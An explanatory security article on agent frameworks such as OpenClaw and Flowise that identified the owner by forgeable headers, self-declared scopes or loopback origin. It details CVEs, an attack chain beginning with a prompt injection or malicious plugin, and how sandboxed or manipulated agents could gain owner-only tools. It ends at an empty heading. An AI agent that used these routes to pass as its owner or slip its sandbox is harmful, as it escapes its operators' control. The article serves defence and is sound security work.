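# Spoofable request headers and loopback trust in AI agent frameworks: how callers pass as the owner, and how to authenticate them

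## How agents receive commands and how a server identifies a caller

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model plans a task and carries it out with tools, running commands, editing files, browsing the web and sending messages, mostly without a person approving each step. An agent framework is the software around the model. It includes a control plane, the interface through which somebody configures the agent and gives it orders. The owner is the person entitled to perform every operation, and anyone who reaches the control plane as the owner can use everything the agent can access. In 2025 and 2026 researchers found several frameworks that recognised the owner by a request header, which is a line of text written by the sender of a web request, or by a connection that seemed to start on the same machine. Neither the header nor the connection's apparent origin shows who is calling.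 An impostor is a caller whom the server mistakes for someone else, usually the owner.

### From the owner's phone to a running command

The open-source framework OpenClaw is a useful example because it is widely used and closely studied. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025, under the name Clawdbot, as a weekend project for commanding a computer by text message from a phone, according to Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*. By late April 2026, more than 360,000 users had starred it on GitHub.

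OpenClaw's central component is the gateway, a server process that exposes the control plane and passes messages between clients, agents and tools. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes the parts a message passes through. Suppose the owner sends a WhatsApp message asking the agent to delete old log files. A channel adapter, code written for that messaging service, picks up the message and checks whether the sender is on a list of people allowed to give commands there. It then identifies the conversation the message belongs to and adds the message to the gateway's queue. The agent runtime assembles a prompt from instruction files, installed skills and the earlier conversation, and sends it to a language model.

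The model answers with a tool call, a structured request for an operation. The runtime handles simple ones itself, such as reading a file or fetching a web page. A command to run on the user's computer goes back through the gateway to a node, a privileged process on that computer. The node compares the text of the command with a list of permitted commands, checks for an approval, and runs it either inside a container (a partly sealed-off environment) or directly on the computer with full access to its files. The reply returns to the phone through the adapter.

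The command-line client, desktop app, web interface and automated scripts connect directly to the gateway, with no adapter or WhatsApp account in between. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the gateway listens for them by default at 127.0.0.1, port 18789, and nodes connect to the same server.

The gateway therefore needs to identify the caller correctly at the start. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) places access control in the layer that matches a message to an agent and a session, before the message reaches the model. The node later checks the command and its approval, but these checks offer little protection if the gateway has already accepted a stranger as the owner.

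Between January 31 and April 15, 2026, researchers filed 470 security advisories against OpenClaw. Suwansathit and colleagues assign 121 of them to the gateway's connection layer, more than to any other part, and 119 to the channel adapters. These are counts of reported flaws, not break-ins, and many of the gateway flaws have nothing to do with identity. For the adapters, they identify a single recurring cause: code that checked permissions against sender details that the sender could change.

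### Requests, connections and tokens

A client program sends a web server an HTTP request, which consists of a method, an address, a set of headers and sometimes a body of data. For example, *HTTP Semantics*, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), defines the Accept-Language header, which lists the languages the client prefers and which the server may ignore. Client software fills in headers like this one, and HTTP has no general step that checks whether they are true.

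A WebSocket connection starts as an HTTP request to switch protocols. Once the server accepts, both sides can send messages at any time over the same connection, which suits an agent that reports progress as it works. OpenClaw's clients connect this way. Only the opening request carries HTTP headers, so a server that identifies callers by their headers does so once for the whole connection.

The loopback addresses 127.0.0.1 and ::1, usually called localhost, let a machine connect to itself. Traffic to them stays inside the machine, so another computer cannot connect directly to a server that listens only on those addresses. It can sometimes still reach the server indirectly, as several of the documented failures show.

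A bearer token is a secret string that a client sends with its request. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines it as a token that any party in possession of it can use. The server checks the token but doesn't check whether the sender is the party it was issued to.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) emerged as what Jones (2026) calls "a practical way to connect AI applications to tools, data, and services". A calendar or database service runs an MCP server, which any agent that supports the protocol can call. An agent therefore takes commands from its owner and is also a caller of tool servers, each of which has to determine whose request it has received.

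### Who is calling, and what they may do

Authentication establishes who a caller is, and authorization decides what that caller may do. People often confuse the two. In *A Look Back at “Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite”*, Steven Bellovin, a network security researcher at AT&T, illustrates the difference with an early fraudulent email. It claimed to come from paypa1.com, with the digit one in place of the final letter, and it did come from there. Bellovin concludes that authentication proves an identity but doesn't establish what its holder is entitled to do.

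OpenClaw's gateway handles both authentication and authorization. It validates a token, then checks whether the caller's role and scope, a named set of operations, cover the request. If the gateway mistakes an impostor for the owner, good authorization rules can't correct the error, because the gateway checks the request against the owner's permissions. Narrow scopes still help by limiting what an impostor can do with any one identity.

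### Three kinds of evidence about a caller

A server can identify a caller using what the caller says about itself, where the connection comes from, and proof that the caller holds a secret or a key. Some of these are much easier to fake than others.

A username, a chat display name, or a header that names its sender as the owner is only a claim, and anyone who can get a message to the server can write a different name in it. OpenClaw at one time accepted such a header. The latest MCP revision, of July 28, 2026, removed sessions from the protocol and asks clients to identify themselves on each request, according to the list of changes from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project. A client's description of itself is useful for logs and compatibility, but it is not a credential.

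When a script on a web page opens a WebSocket connection, the browser adds an Origin header with the website's address, so the server can reject pages it does not recognize. This check is reliable only for connections from browsers. *The WebSocket Protocol* (Fette and Melnikov, 2011) notes that other programs can send any origin they like.

Network location is harder to fake from a distance. An attacker can put a false source address on outgoing data, but the replies go to the real holder of that address, so the attacker has to intercept them or manage without them. A loopback connection usually does come from the same machine, but not necessarily from the owner. Any program running there may be able to open one, including a program that belongs to another user of a shared computer. A stranger's web page can cause the owner's browser to open one, and the agent itself can do so after reading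 instructions in an email. A reverse proxy, a server that receives outside requests and passes them on to another server, can make requests from anywhere on the internet look local. The proxy may record the original address in a forwarding header, but a gateway that relies on that header is again trusting text that could be forged.

When a server identifies callers by a password or bearer token, an impostor needs only a copy, and copies turn up in log files, configuration files and intercepted traffic. A private key is safer because a client can prove it holds the key without sending it. OpenClaw's gateway requires every client that connects to sign a nonce, a fresh random value issued for that connection. An eavesdropper who records the signature cannot reuse it with the next nonce. To pass as the client, an impostor needs the key itself or control of the device or program that can use it.

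A signature is only as trustworthy as the step that first approved its key. OpenClaw calls this step pairing. A new device needs approval, and the gateway then issues it a token for later connections. But OpenClaw's documentation allows automatic approval for direct loopback connections. A key can then become trusted because of where the connection comes from, which is weaker evidence than a signature. The documentation adds that the gateway's ordinary authentication still applies to every connection, including local ones, so automatic pairing does not by itself give callers unauthenticated access. It comes much closer to doing so if the operator has also turned off the shared secret.

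### Why developers trust the local machine

According to OpenClaw's documentation, the purpose of automatic approval is "to keep same-host UX smooth" (UX is user experience). A header or loopback check needs no setup, so the tool works as soon as it starts, whereas someone has to generate a token, store it, copy it into every client and replace it after a leak.

The habit also began for a good reason. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP's designers first had in mind a single AI application talking to a local server process over stdio (standard input and output). Stdio here is a private channel between a program and a process it has started. Other programs cannot simply connect to it, so the server has one expected caller and little need to identify it. If the same server listens on a loopback port instead, every local program may be able to call it, even though the tool looks just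 as local to its developer.

Li and colleagues argue that the choices that made OpenClaw easy for non-technical users also created its worst vulnerabilities. They list the messaging interface, the single background process with access to the whole system, and the open marketplace for add-ons. They don't list loopback trust, so their argument supports a general trade-off between ease of use and security but is not evidence of any particular flaw. Perhaps more telling, they compared eight frameworks and found none that combined running primarily on the user's own machine with security fit for a large company.

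### The precedent of rlogin and rsh

Servers were already trusting callers based on which machine they connected from in the early 1980s, when the Berkeley version of Unix introduced rlogin for logging in to another machine and rsh for running a command there. An administrator or an ordinary user could list trusted machines, and people connecting from those machines needed no password.

According to the *rlogind(8) bsd man page*, the rlogin server first checked that the client's source port, a number attached to the connection, was between 512 and 1023. Unix reserved ports below 1024 for privileged programs, so a low number suggested that the other machine's administrator had approved the software. The server then looked up the machine name for the source address. Next, the client sent the user's username, as *BSD Rlogin* (Kantor, 1991) describes. Rlogin therefore identified the machine by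 its network address and the person by the username the client sent. Agent frameworks would rely on the same two kinds of evidence forty years later.

Trusting a machine by its address did not stay safe for long. Robert Morris described an attack on rsh in a 1985 technical report, as Bellovin (2002) recalled on a NetBSD mailing list. The two ends of an internet connection exchange starting numbers to confirm that each can receive the other's messages, but Berkeley's software chose its numbers predictably. An attacker could pose as a trusted machine, guess the number in a reply sent elsewhere, and continue as if the reply had arrived. Rik Farrow wrote that Kevin Mitnick later used this form of address spoofing in a Christmas Day break-in.

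In *Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite* (1989), Bellovin argued that there were so many ways to fake a source address that authentication by address was "all but worthless". He compared it to a cheap lock on a filing cabinet, which stops only the more or less honest, and called for cryptographic authentication instead. Reserved ports gave no assurance on a single-user computer either, because its owner could run any program with full privileges.

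In a later commentary, Bellovin added a weakness that required no address forgery. The server looked up a machine's name from its address, and whoever controlled the block of addresses also controlled the answer, so an attacker could register a trusted machine's name for an untrusted address. This is the closest precedent for the agent cases, because the server performed its check correctly but on information the attacker had supplied.

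Kantor conceded that passwordless login was "extremely convenient" but warned that an attacker who compromised one machine could get into every other machine configured to trust it. The proposed compromise was to allow passwordless login from only one workstation, which limits the damage but does not verify who is using that workstation.

### Spoofing and the confused deputy

Security researchers classify such flaws as *CWE-290*, "authentication bypass by spoofing", in the catalogue of software weaknesses maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. The entry covers authentication schemes that a caller can defeat by faking the evidence. Its narrower variants cover reliance on an IP address, on a machine name looked up from that address, and on the Referer header, in which a browser reports the page a visitor came from. One listed example is an internet telephone product that trusted both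 a forgeable header and the loopback address, so callers could get past authentication by writing 127.0.0.1 into a request header. MITRE says that checking an address can be a useful part of authentication but advises against making it the only factor.

The category fits forged headers better than loopback trust, where the address is often genuine but a legitimate program has connected on someone else's behalf. An older term for such a program is a confused deputy, a program that uses its legitimate rights at the prompting of someone who lacks them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at a timesharing company that had permission to write usage statistics into a system directory. A user told it to write its debugging output to the company's billing file, and it overwrote the file. The compiler had authority from both the user and the system but no way to indicate which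 it was using.

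## OpenClaw: a request header that named its sender as the owner

OpenClaw let its programs indicate whose authority they were using, which Hardy's compiler had no way to do. They did this in a request header, and OpenClaw accepted whatever they wrote there. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-44118 in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. It affected every version up to 2026.4.21, and OpenClaw fixed it in 2026.4.22.

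### What the server checked

The flaw was in a small MCP server that the gateway starts on the same machine, separate from its main entrance on port 18789. OpenClaw can hand a task to a separate agent program that runs from the command line, such as OpenAI's Codex, and that program calls OpenClaw's own tools through the MCP server. In source code from April 18, 2026 (OpenClaw, 2026), the server listened only on 127.0.0.1. Each time it started, it generated a single bearer token from 32 random bytes, too many to guess, which all clients shared.

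The request-handling code that OpenClaw (2026) shipped at the time took each request through these steps:

1. The server rejected requests for the wrong address or with the wrong method.
2. If the request had an Origin header, the server used it to turn away web pages from outside the machine. Requests without one went on to the next check.
3. It compared the bearer token with its own and rejected the request if they differed.
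4. It read four more headers: the conversation the request belonged to, the messaging channel, the account, and whether the sender was the owner. If the owner header contained the word "true", the server recorded the sender as the owner.
5. It used those four values to select the tools available to the request, and then carried out the call.

A valid token showed only that the gateway had at some point given the sender the secret. It didn't show the sender's role, because a program working for the owner and a program working for a guest held the same token. Nothing tied the token check to the owner header, so any client with a token could claim to be the owner, and the server had no way to detect a false claim.

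In normal use the header was accurate. According to Cyera's *Four New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* (2026), its value came from an environment variable, a named setting that a program passes to the programs it starts. But a program can change its own copy of the setting, or ignore it and write the header itself, so the program that the header was supposed to restrict could choose the header's value.

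OpenClaw's developers had worked on this same endpoint only days before. The notes for version 2026.4.15-beta.1 list two improvements to it: the browser check in step 2, and a token comparison that always takes the same time, so that nobody can work out the token piece by piece from how quickly the server rejects a guess. Both are sensible measures for keeping strangers out, but the owner header concerned callers who already had access. I suspect that is how it survived the review.

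Researchers disagree slightly about how to classify this mistake. Cyera describes a server that authenticated the request correctly and then authorized it wrongly. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44118* (2026) lists it both as improper access control and under the spoofing category, CWE-290. Spoofing seems to me the better label, because whether a caller is the owner is a question about identity. The server used a secret to verify that the caller was one of its clients, but accepted the client's own claim that it belonged to the owner.

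### Two tokens instead of one

According to OpenClaw's advisory, reproduced by the security company Corgea, the server now issues one token for owners and another for non-owners, and it decides whether the sender is the owner "exclusively from which token authenticated the request". OpenClaw's own programs no longer send the owner header, and the server no longer trusts it.

Miggo, another security company, traced the change through the code. Its write-up expands MCP as "Master Control Program", which is wrong, but its account of the old functions matches OpenClaw's source. The function that checked the token now checks for both tokens and passes on the role that belongs to the one it found. In outline, the two designs look like this:

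```
Up to 2026.4.21

  token = one random secret for all clients

  for each request:
      if request.token is not token:  reject
      is_owner = what the request's owner header says

From 2026.4.22

  owner_token, non_owner_token = two different secrets

  for each request:
      if request.token is owner_token:           is_owner = yes
      else if request.token is non_owner_token:  is_owner = no
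      else:                                      reject
```

A non-owner program can still set the header to any value, but this no longer has any effect. To pass as the owner, it now has to steal the owner token, whereas before it only had to write a word in the header. Removing the header from OpenClaw's own requests was also worthwhile, because a developer might later have found it there and used it again.

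The fix made OpenClaw no less convenient for users, because the gateway generates and distributes both tokens itself. Ease of setup therefore can't have been the reason for the shortcut.

OpenClaw's advisory mentions only the owner header. The old code also let the caller name its conversation, channel and account, and used all three to select tools. A false channel or account might therefore have changed which tools a caller could use, and OpenClaw doesn't address that possibility. For conversations, OpenClaw's general position is that a session key only routes a request and grants no rights.

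OpenClaw fixed this flaw by determining ownership from server-issued bearer tokens, which nobody could spoof. The old version was vulnerable because it didn't do this. The CVE description is likely to mislead readers because it presents the fix as the flaw. VulnCheck, the security firm that assigned the CVE number, wrote that OpenClaw determined ownership "from spoofable server-issued bearer tokens in request headers".

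The confusion probably started with the advisory's title, "MCP loopback owner context is derived from server-issued bearer tokens", which describes the code after the fix, as the titles of code changes often do. VulnCheck seems to have read it as a description of the flaw and added the word "spoofable", which OpenClaw had used for the header. OSV's *CVE-2026-44118* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, repeats VulnCheck's text, and GitLab uses the advisory's title as its whole description. Upgrading fixes the flaw, but a developer who relied on the CVE text to avoid the same mistake in another product might make the tokens longer or replace them more often and leave the header unchanged.

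### Cyera's chain of four flaws

OpenClaw credits Vladimir Tokarev with reporting the flaw, while Cyera, which sells data-security software, credits its research team. According to Cyera's timeline, the team reported the flaw privately on April 22, 2026, and OpenClaw published the advisory and merged the fix the next day. Cyera announced the flaw and three others on May 15 in *Claw Chain* (2026). By then OpenClaw had fixed all four, in version 2026.4.22 according to The Hacker News.

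The chain starts when an attacker gets code running inside OpenShell, one of the sandboxes in which OpenClaw can confine an agent's work. A malicious plugin could do this, or a prompt injection, which is text that an agent reads as material and then obeys as an instruction. Cyera arranges the four flaws in the steps that follow:

| Step | Flaw | What went wrong | Cyera's score |
|---|---|---|---|
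| Reading secrets | CVE-2026-44113 | The sandbox checked a file's location and opened the file separately, so code could switch the file in between and read one outside | 7.7 |
| Reading secrets | CVE-2026-44115 | The check on permitted commands missed values that the shell fills in later, so an approved command could reveal stored keys | 8.8 |
| Gaining control | CVE-2026-44118 | The server accepted the caller's claim to be the owner | 7.8 |
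| Staying in place | CVE-2026-44112 | The gap between checking and opening a file also affected writing | 9.6 |

According to Cyera's longer technical account, an attacker with code in the sandbox could use the two file flaws and the owner header in parallel. The flaw in command checking was a separate opportunity that existed only in some configurations. The four flaws were therefore less dependent on one another than the word "chain" suggests, and fixing the other three would not have stopped an attacker from using the owner header.

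Cyera also says that exploiting the header flaw required access to the server's loopback address and a process that already held a valid token. Those conditions don't support its broader claim that any successful code execution within OpenClaw could lead to control of the agent environment. A container normally has its own loopback address, so code inside one does not automatically reach a server on the host's loopback address, and it would still need the token. Cyera explains how the steps could be combined but doesn't report running the whole sequence against an installation. I would treat the header flaw as well established, since the source code shows it plainly, and the full sequence as plausible.

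GitLab rates the flaw's severity at 7.8 out of 10 under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and VulnCheck rates it at 8.5 under version 4.0. The scores differ only because the two versions use different formulas. Both organizations judged that the attacker needs local access and some existing rights, that the attack is easy and requires nothing from the user, and that the damage to secrecy, integrity and availability is high. The gap is much larger for some of the other flaws, such as CVE-2026-44112, for which The Hacker News lists both 9.6 and 6.3.

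Cyera reports that in May 2026 the search engine Shodan, which catalogues devices reachable from the internet, found more than 65,000 public OpenClaw servers, while a similar service, ZoomEye, found more than 180,000. Cyera does not explain the difference. Such services can differ in how they recognise a product and how long they keep old results, so either figure could be far off.

Neither Shodan nor ZoomEye counts installations open to this flaw, because the vulnerable server listened only on 127.0.0.1, where they cannot see it. A laptop with no public address could have the flaw, and a gateway on the public internet could be running the repaired version. Public exposure matters indirectly, because it gives strangers more chances to get instructions to an agent. The useful number would be how many unrepaired installations ran programs on behalf of somebody other than the owner, which neither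 search engine could measure.

### Whether a local caller can be a threat

A flaw that requires local access matters only if some local user or process is not already trusted. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* gives each gateway a single trust boundary, meant for one operator or for a team whose members trust each other. Under this model, people who don't trust each other should run separate gateways, preferably under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines. Anyone who can change the gateway's files on the host counts as a trusted operator.

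A program running under the owner's account can usually change those files, so under this rule OpenClaw in effect trusts all such programs. An early 2026 version of OpenClaw's security policy gives installed plugins the same trust as local code on the gateway's machine, and OpenClaw does not accept a security report that shows only malicious behavior by a plugin. By default, agents may also run commands on the host without approval, which OpenClaw describes as "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself".

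I think a forged owner header matters little when the program sending it can already rewrite the gateway's configuration, because that program gains nothing by pretending to be the owner. But not every program that could call the server has that access. If every local caller were the owner, OpenClaw wouldn't have needed a header to tell the owner apart from other callers.

Sandboxed code is the clearest exception. A sandbox is meant to keep a program away from the gateway's files, so a sandboxed program can't edit the configuration directly. If it had a token and could reach the server, the owner header gave it powers it couldn't otherwise get, including control of the gateway's settings and scheduled jobs. In that setup the header was a sandbox bypass, and OpenClaw accepts reports of sandbox bypasses under its own policy.

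OpenClaw's position is more convincing for plugins. A plugin outside the sandbox can already read settings and run commands on the host, so the header gave it little or no additional access. People who install a plugin from a public marketplace may not understand that they are giving it as much control as the owner has, but that is a problem with plugins that using two tokens doesn't solve.

Even by OpenClaw's definition, other users of the same computer are outside the boundary, because OpenClaw recommends a separate operating-system account for each boundary. Such a user normally can't change the owner's files but can connect to a loopback port. The server refused any request without the original token, whatever the headers contained, so the other user would first have had to find a copy of the token.

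OpenClaw's position is hardest to defend when an agent serves people other than its owner, such as colleagues, friends or customers. OpenClaw accepts that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares in that agent's powers. But it also reserves some tools for the owner, and it has treated breaches of that limit as flaws. OSV's *GHSA-2hm8-rqrm-xfjq* (2026), an advisory from March, describes a flaw that let people reach owner-only actions through direct messages even though the gateway had correctly identified them as non-owners.

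Suppose a customer's message causes the gateway to start a command-line agent. The agent runs locally on the owner's machine, probably under the owner's account and with a valid token, but it is acting for the customer rather than the owner. How much the header flaw adds would depend on what else the agent can do. If it can run any command on the host, it could change the gateway's files directly. If the owner has confined it or limited its tools, the header could let it bypass those restrictions.

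OpenClaw doesn't really dispute this. It advises operators in its trust model to "assume the model can be manipulated", and it writes in an advisory that OSV reproduces that the agent "is not a trusted principal" in its security model. The advisory for the header flaw is rated high severity, and the fix took about a day. OpenClaw didn't use its trusted-operator position to dismiss the report. That position is a fair reason to dismiss many reports about what an owner's software can do on the owner's computer, but not this one.

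### Non-owners reach the same tools again

In version 2026.4.24, just after the repair, OpenClaw fixed CVE-2026-53818, a second flaw that let non-owners use owner-only tools through the same local server. A non-owner could bypass both the policy that reserves those tools for the owner and any extra checks the operator had set to run before each tool call. GitLab's *CVE-2026-53818* (2026) classifies the flaw as missing authorization and scores it 6.6, and VulnCheck scores it 6.9 under the newer scoring system.

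Every version before 2026.4.24 had this flaw, including 2026.4.22 with its two new tokens. The tokens let the server correctly identify whether a caller was the owner, but the code on this path ran the tool without checking the result. In Corgea's copy of the advisory, OpenClaw restates that it trusts operators and installed plugins, and adds that the practical impact depends on whether "lower-trust input can reach that path".

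Policy checks seem to have been easy to overlook on this route. GitLab's *GHSA-qh2f-99mv-mrcf* (2026) describes a related gap that let a caller bypass the local server's list of forbidden commands by starting a new session through that server. OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.5.12. An agent framework offers the same tools by several routes, including chat, the command line and the local server. If developers enforce a rule separately on each route and forget one, callers can use that route to get around the rule.

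Another flaw, CVE-2026-53814, let somebody who held only an automation secret reach owner-only tools. OpenClaw lets outside services start agent runs automatically if they present this secret, called a hook token. According to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53814*, the gateway gave the program it started for such a run the same owner token that it used in the owner's interactive sessions. Corgea notes that the person who reported the flaw demonstrated it with a scheduled job that would persist after the run.

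The local server worked as OpenClaw had redesigned it when it accepted an owner token and treated the caller as the owner. The gateway had already supplied the wrong token, and the server could not detect the error. OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.5.20. Installations with hooks turned off were never affected.

*CVE-2026-62195 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes another flaw that begins with that same release. It affects versions from 2026.5.20 up to, but not including, 2026.6.6, and again let callers with lower trust run owner-only tools through the local MCP server. The description mentions "configured input paths" but doesn't identify the cause in the code. VulnCheck classifies the flaw as incorrect permission assignment, a category too broad to show what went wrong. The starting version suggests that a change in 2026.5.20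 introduced the flaw, possibly the fix for the hook flaw, but that is a guess from the dates.

VulnCheck scored CVE-2026-62195 at 8.7 and marked it as exploitable over a network, whereas it had marked the original header flaw as local. If that is right, an outsider didn't need to connect to the loopback address. They could send something through a channel the owner had set up, and OpenClaw would carry it to the server. I think this is the best argument against treating a loopback flaw as purely local, but it rests mostly on VulnCheck's judgment because so little has been published about the cause. Only versions 2026.6.6 and later have all of these fixes.

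Even if the gateway gave every program the correct token and enforced its policy on every route, the two tokens would not protect against the owner's own agent, which holds the owner token legitimately. If a web page or an email misleads the agent, its request still passes every test the server can apply. OpenClaw addressed part of this problem in version 2026.4.23, in the advisory that says the agent is not a trusted principal. Only owners could reach the function that changes the gateway's configuration, and OpenClaw had relied on a list of forbidden changes to protect it from the owner's agent. It replaced that list with a short list of permitted changes, mainly to prompts and model settings, and the gateway now refuses any other change an agent requests.

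## Flowise and others: callers that declare their own status or permissions

Flowise, an open-source tool for building language-model workflows and agents by arranging blocks on a screen, had a flaw much like the one in OpenClaw's owner header. Its server skipped authorization for any logged-in user whose request had a header marking it as internal. MITRE's *Flowise Authorization Bypass via Spoofed x-request-from Header* (2026) lists the flaw as CVE-2026-30820, affecting every version before 3.0.13.

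### The order of checks in Flowise

Browsers and other programs control Flowise through web addresses that begin with /api/v1. Each request first passes through middleware, a layer of code that can let a request continue or turn it away. According to the advisory in OSV's *GHSA-wvhq-wp8g-c7vq* (2026), which quotes the code, the middleware worked in this order:

1. If the address was on a whitelist of addresses open to everyone, the middleware let the request through.
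2. Otherwise it read a header called x-request-from. If the value was "internal", it checked the sender's login session, and a valid session was enough for the request to continue.
3. If the header was missing or had another value, the middleware required an API key, a secret meant for programs. It rejected an invalid key. For a valid one, it looked up the key's owner and attached that information to the request.

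The header let the sender choose which credential the server would check, but step 2 still required a login. A valid session identified the user, but the middleware never checked whether that user was allowed to perform the operation. MITRE's record classifies the flaw as incorrect authorization, which fits better here than it did for OpenClaw's owner header because Flowise had identified the user correctly.

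The person who reported the flaw sent the same request twice with the same session cookie, which shows that a user has logged in. Flowise created a new API key when the request included the header and refused when it didn't. Since a session alone was not enough, Flowise's own browser interface presumably sent the header with its requests. If so, "internal" referred to code running in the user's browser, where any user could read and copy the header.

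The advisory claims more than its test shows, because it doesn't give the role of the account used, and an administrator would have got the same two results. The code is better evidence, since step 2 passes the request on without checking the user's role. Flowise accepted that reading when it published the advisory and a fix.

### What a low-privilege tenant could reach

A tenant here is someone who shares a Flowise installation with other people or organizations. According to OSV, a tenant with no special role could create API keys and reach the credential store, which holds the secrets that workflows use to log in to other services. The tenant could also reach tool settings and the endpoint that runs custom functions, which are code that users add to a workflow. The advisory mentions full control of the system only in combination with a second flaw, such as one that lets a custom function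 run commands on the server.

A new API key could be an impostor's most lasting gain, because it works without the header or the session. Upgrading may not cancel a key the impostor already created, so operators should also look for unfamiliar keys. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-30820* recommends replacing any keys and credentials that unauthorized users may have read.

The flaw has a score of 8.7 out of 10 in MITRE's record, which seems fair for a shared installation. On a computer where the only Flowise user is also its owner, the header gives that user no new access. In March 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) noted in the same record that a demonstration of the attack existed, but did not report any real attacks.

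### How the repaired version decides

Flowise's release notes for 3.0.13, which NewReleases reproduces, don't mention the header, but two entries look relevant. Flowise added permissions to API keys and changed how it configures request routing to endpoints. SentinelOne writes that the patch stops relying on the header for authorization, but it labels the text as AI-generated, so the page is weak evidence of what the code does.

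Later flaws show more about how Flowise now decides whether to allow a request. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-70475* describes a function that checks a user's permissions before allowing access to the records of workflow runs. One endpoint lacked that check until version 3.1.3, so any logged-in user could alter the records in their workspace. Newer versions therefore check at each endpoint whether the user has permission for the operation. Version 3.0.13 probably introduced or extended these checks, but the release notes don't make clear which. With the checks in place, the header could do little harm even if it still determined whether the server looks for a session or an API key, as long as both lead to the same permission check.

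Developers who check each address separately can forget one, as already seen in OpenClaw. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-46444* (2026), a group of Flowise addresses for managing stored documents required an API key but checked no permissions until version 3.1.2. VulnCheck's *Flowise authentication bypass via OAuth2 credential refresh endpoint* explains that Flowise compared only the beginning of an address with the whitelist in step 1, so someone without a login could extend a public address into a private one and make Flowise renew another user's stored credentials. That flaw affects versions up to and including 3.1.4, so the fix for the header doesn't remove it.

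### Scopes that OpenClaw clients chose for themselves

In OpenClaw, a client could declare its own permissions. When it connects to the gateway, it lists the scopes it is requesting. This is useful because a program that only displays the agent's status can request fewer permissions than its user is allowed, which limits the damage if the program goes wrong. But the gateway has to check the request against a record of what the owner approved.

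The gateway has such a record for paired devices, but it had none for certain backend programs that connected with its shared token or password and no device identity. According to GCVE's *GHSA-RQPP-RJJ8-7WV8* (2026), the gateway let these clients keep whatever scopes they had declared, including the administrative scope operator.admin. The flaw, CVE-2026-22172, affected versions up to 2026.3.11. OpenClaw fixed it in 2026.3.12 by clearing any scopes on such connections that nothing on the server supports.

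Under OpenClaw's trust model, whoever holds the gateway's shared secret is probably the owner or someone the owner trusts, in which case the flaw gives them no additional access. The flaw matters when the operator has given the secret to a program that is supposed to have a more limited role. OpenClaw rated the flaw critical and wrote that it "crossed the intended authorization boundary".

The March fix covered connections from outside the Control UI, OpenClaw's browser interface. Two months later, OpenClaw had to fix the Control UI as well. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53821* describes installations in which a proxy identifies each user to the gateway. Even when the proxy correctly identified a user as restricted, the gateway took that user's scopes from another header that the client had written, and kept them until the connection closed.

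OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.5.18 by making the header a cap, so a client can use it to give up permissions but not to gain them. SecureLayer7 warns that operators can undo the fix by turning off device authentication for the Control UI.

### Pairing and the wrong record

A record of approved scopes doesn't help if the gateway checks the record for the wrong party. This happened in CVE-2026-32922, which affected OpenClaw up to version 2026.3.8. The flaw was in the function that rotates (replaces) a device's token. The caller named a paired device and the scopes the new token should have.

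According to Corgea's copy of the advisory, the gateway checked that the owner had approved those scopes for the device, but not that the caller held them. Someone with only the scope for managing pairings could therefore name an administrator's device and receive an administrator's token. On installations with connected nodes, that person could then change command approvals and run commands on those computers. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.3.11 by refusing to issue a token with broader scopes than the caller has.

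In outline, the two OpenClaw flaws and their repairs look like this. The sign ∩ stands for the scopes that appear in both lists:

```
Opening a connection

  flawed:    granted = requested
  repaired:  granted = requested ∩ approved for this client

Replacing a device's token

  flawed:    granted = requested ∩ approved for the device
  repaired:  granted = requested ∩ approved for the device
                                 ∩ held by the caller
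```

This is a simplified version of the code, and the real code may reject an excessive request instead of trimming it. If a client has no approved scopes, the second line grants it nothing, which matches the March repair.

CVE-2026-22172 closely resembles the Flowise flaw. The caller wrote "operator.admin" instead of "internal", but both servers treated a request for rights as proof that the caller had them. CVE-2026-32922 is less similar, because the gateway did have proof of an approval, but that approval belonged to another device. It is closer to Hardy's confused deputy, since the gateway was entitled to issue administrator tokens and issued one to someone who wasn't entitled to it.

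OpenClaw's pairing process had a similar flaw. According to *CVE-2026-53862* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, someone with access to a temporary pairing token could reuse it before approval and request broader scopes than intended. INCIBE lists the severity as low, at 2.3, and OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.5.12.

### BadHost: a header that changed what the check examined

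An impostor can also get past a check without claiming any status or permission. In CVE-2026-48710, which its discoverers named BadHost, a malformed Host header could get a request past the authentication of a service that used Starlette, a Python toolkit for web services. FastAPI, a framework used in many AI services, is built on Starlette. Starlette 1.0.1 fixes the flaw.

The Host header gives the name of the site that a client wants, since one server may host several. The first line of the request separately gives the path, the part of a web address that identifies a page or function. OSV's *GHSA-86qp-5c8j-p5mr* (2026), which carries the maintainers' advisory, explains what went wrong when Starlette put the two together:

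1. Starlette joined the Host value and the path to rebuild the full web address. It didn't check that the Host value was a valid host name.
2. It then split the rebuilt address into its parts. If the Host value contained a character that normally starts a path or a query, the split came in the wrong place, and the resulting path differed from the one the client had requested.
3. Middleware that read the rebuilt path could see a public page and let the request through.
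4. Starlette's router, which selects the function to run, used the original path and ran the protected function.

X41 D-Sec's *Request Host Header not Validated in Starlette* (2026) demonstrates the flaw with a small application whose middleware blocked every page except the front page. A request with a malformed Host header opened a blocked page without a login. The header contained no information about the sender's identity. The middleware applied its rule correctly, but to a different page from the one the router served.

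Flowise's header also affected which check the server performed, but it did so by describing the sender. Flowise and OpenClaw could therefore fix the problem by no longer letting the caller decide its own rights. Starlette still needs the client to specify which site it wants, so version 1.0.1 validates the Host value and uses the server's own address if the value is malformed.

Developers can also avoid the problem in their own code by attaching authentication to the function that will run, or by reading the original path instead of the rebuilt one, as X41 D-Sec recommends. This remains good advice after the upgrade, because a malformed path can also change the host name that an application reads from the rebuilt address (OSV, *GHSA-jp82-jpqv-5vv3*, 2026).

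### How far BadHost reached

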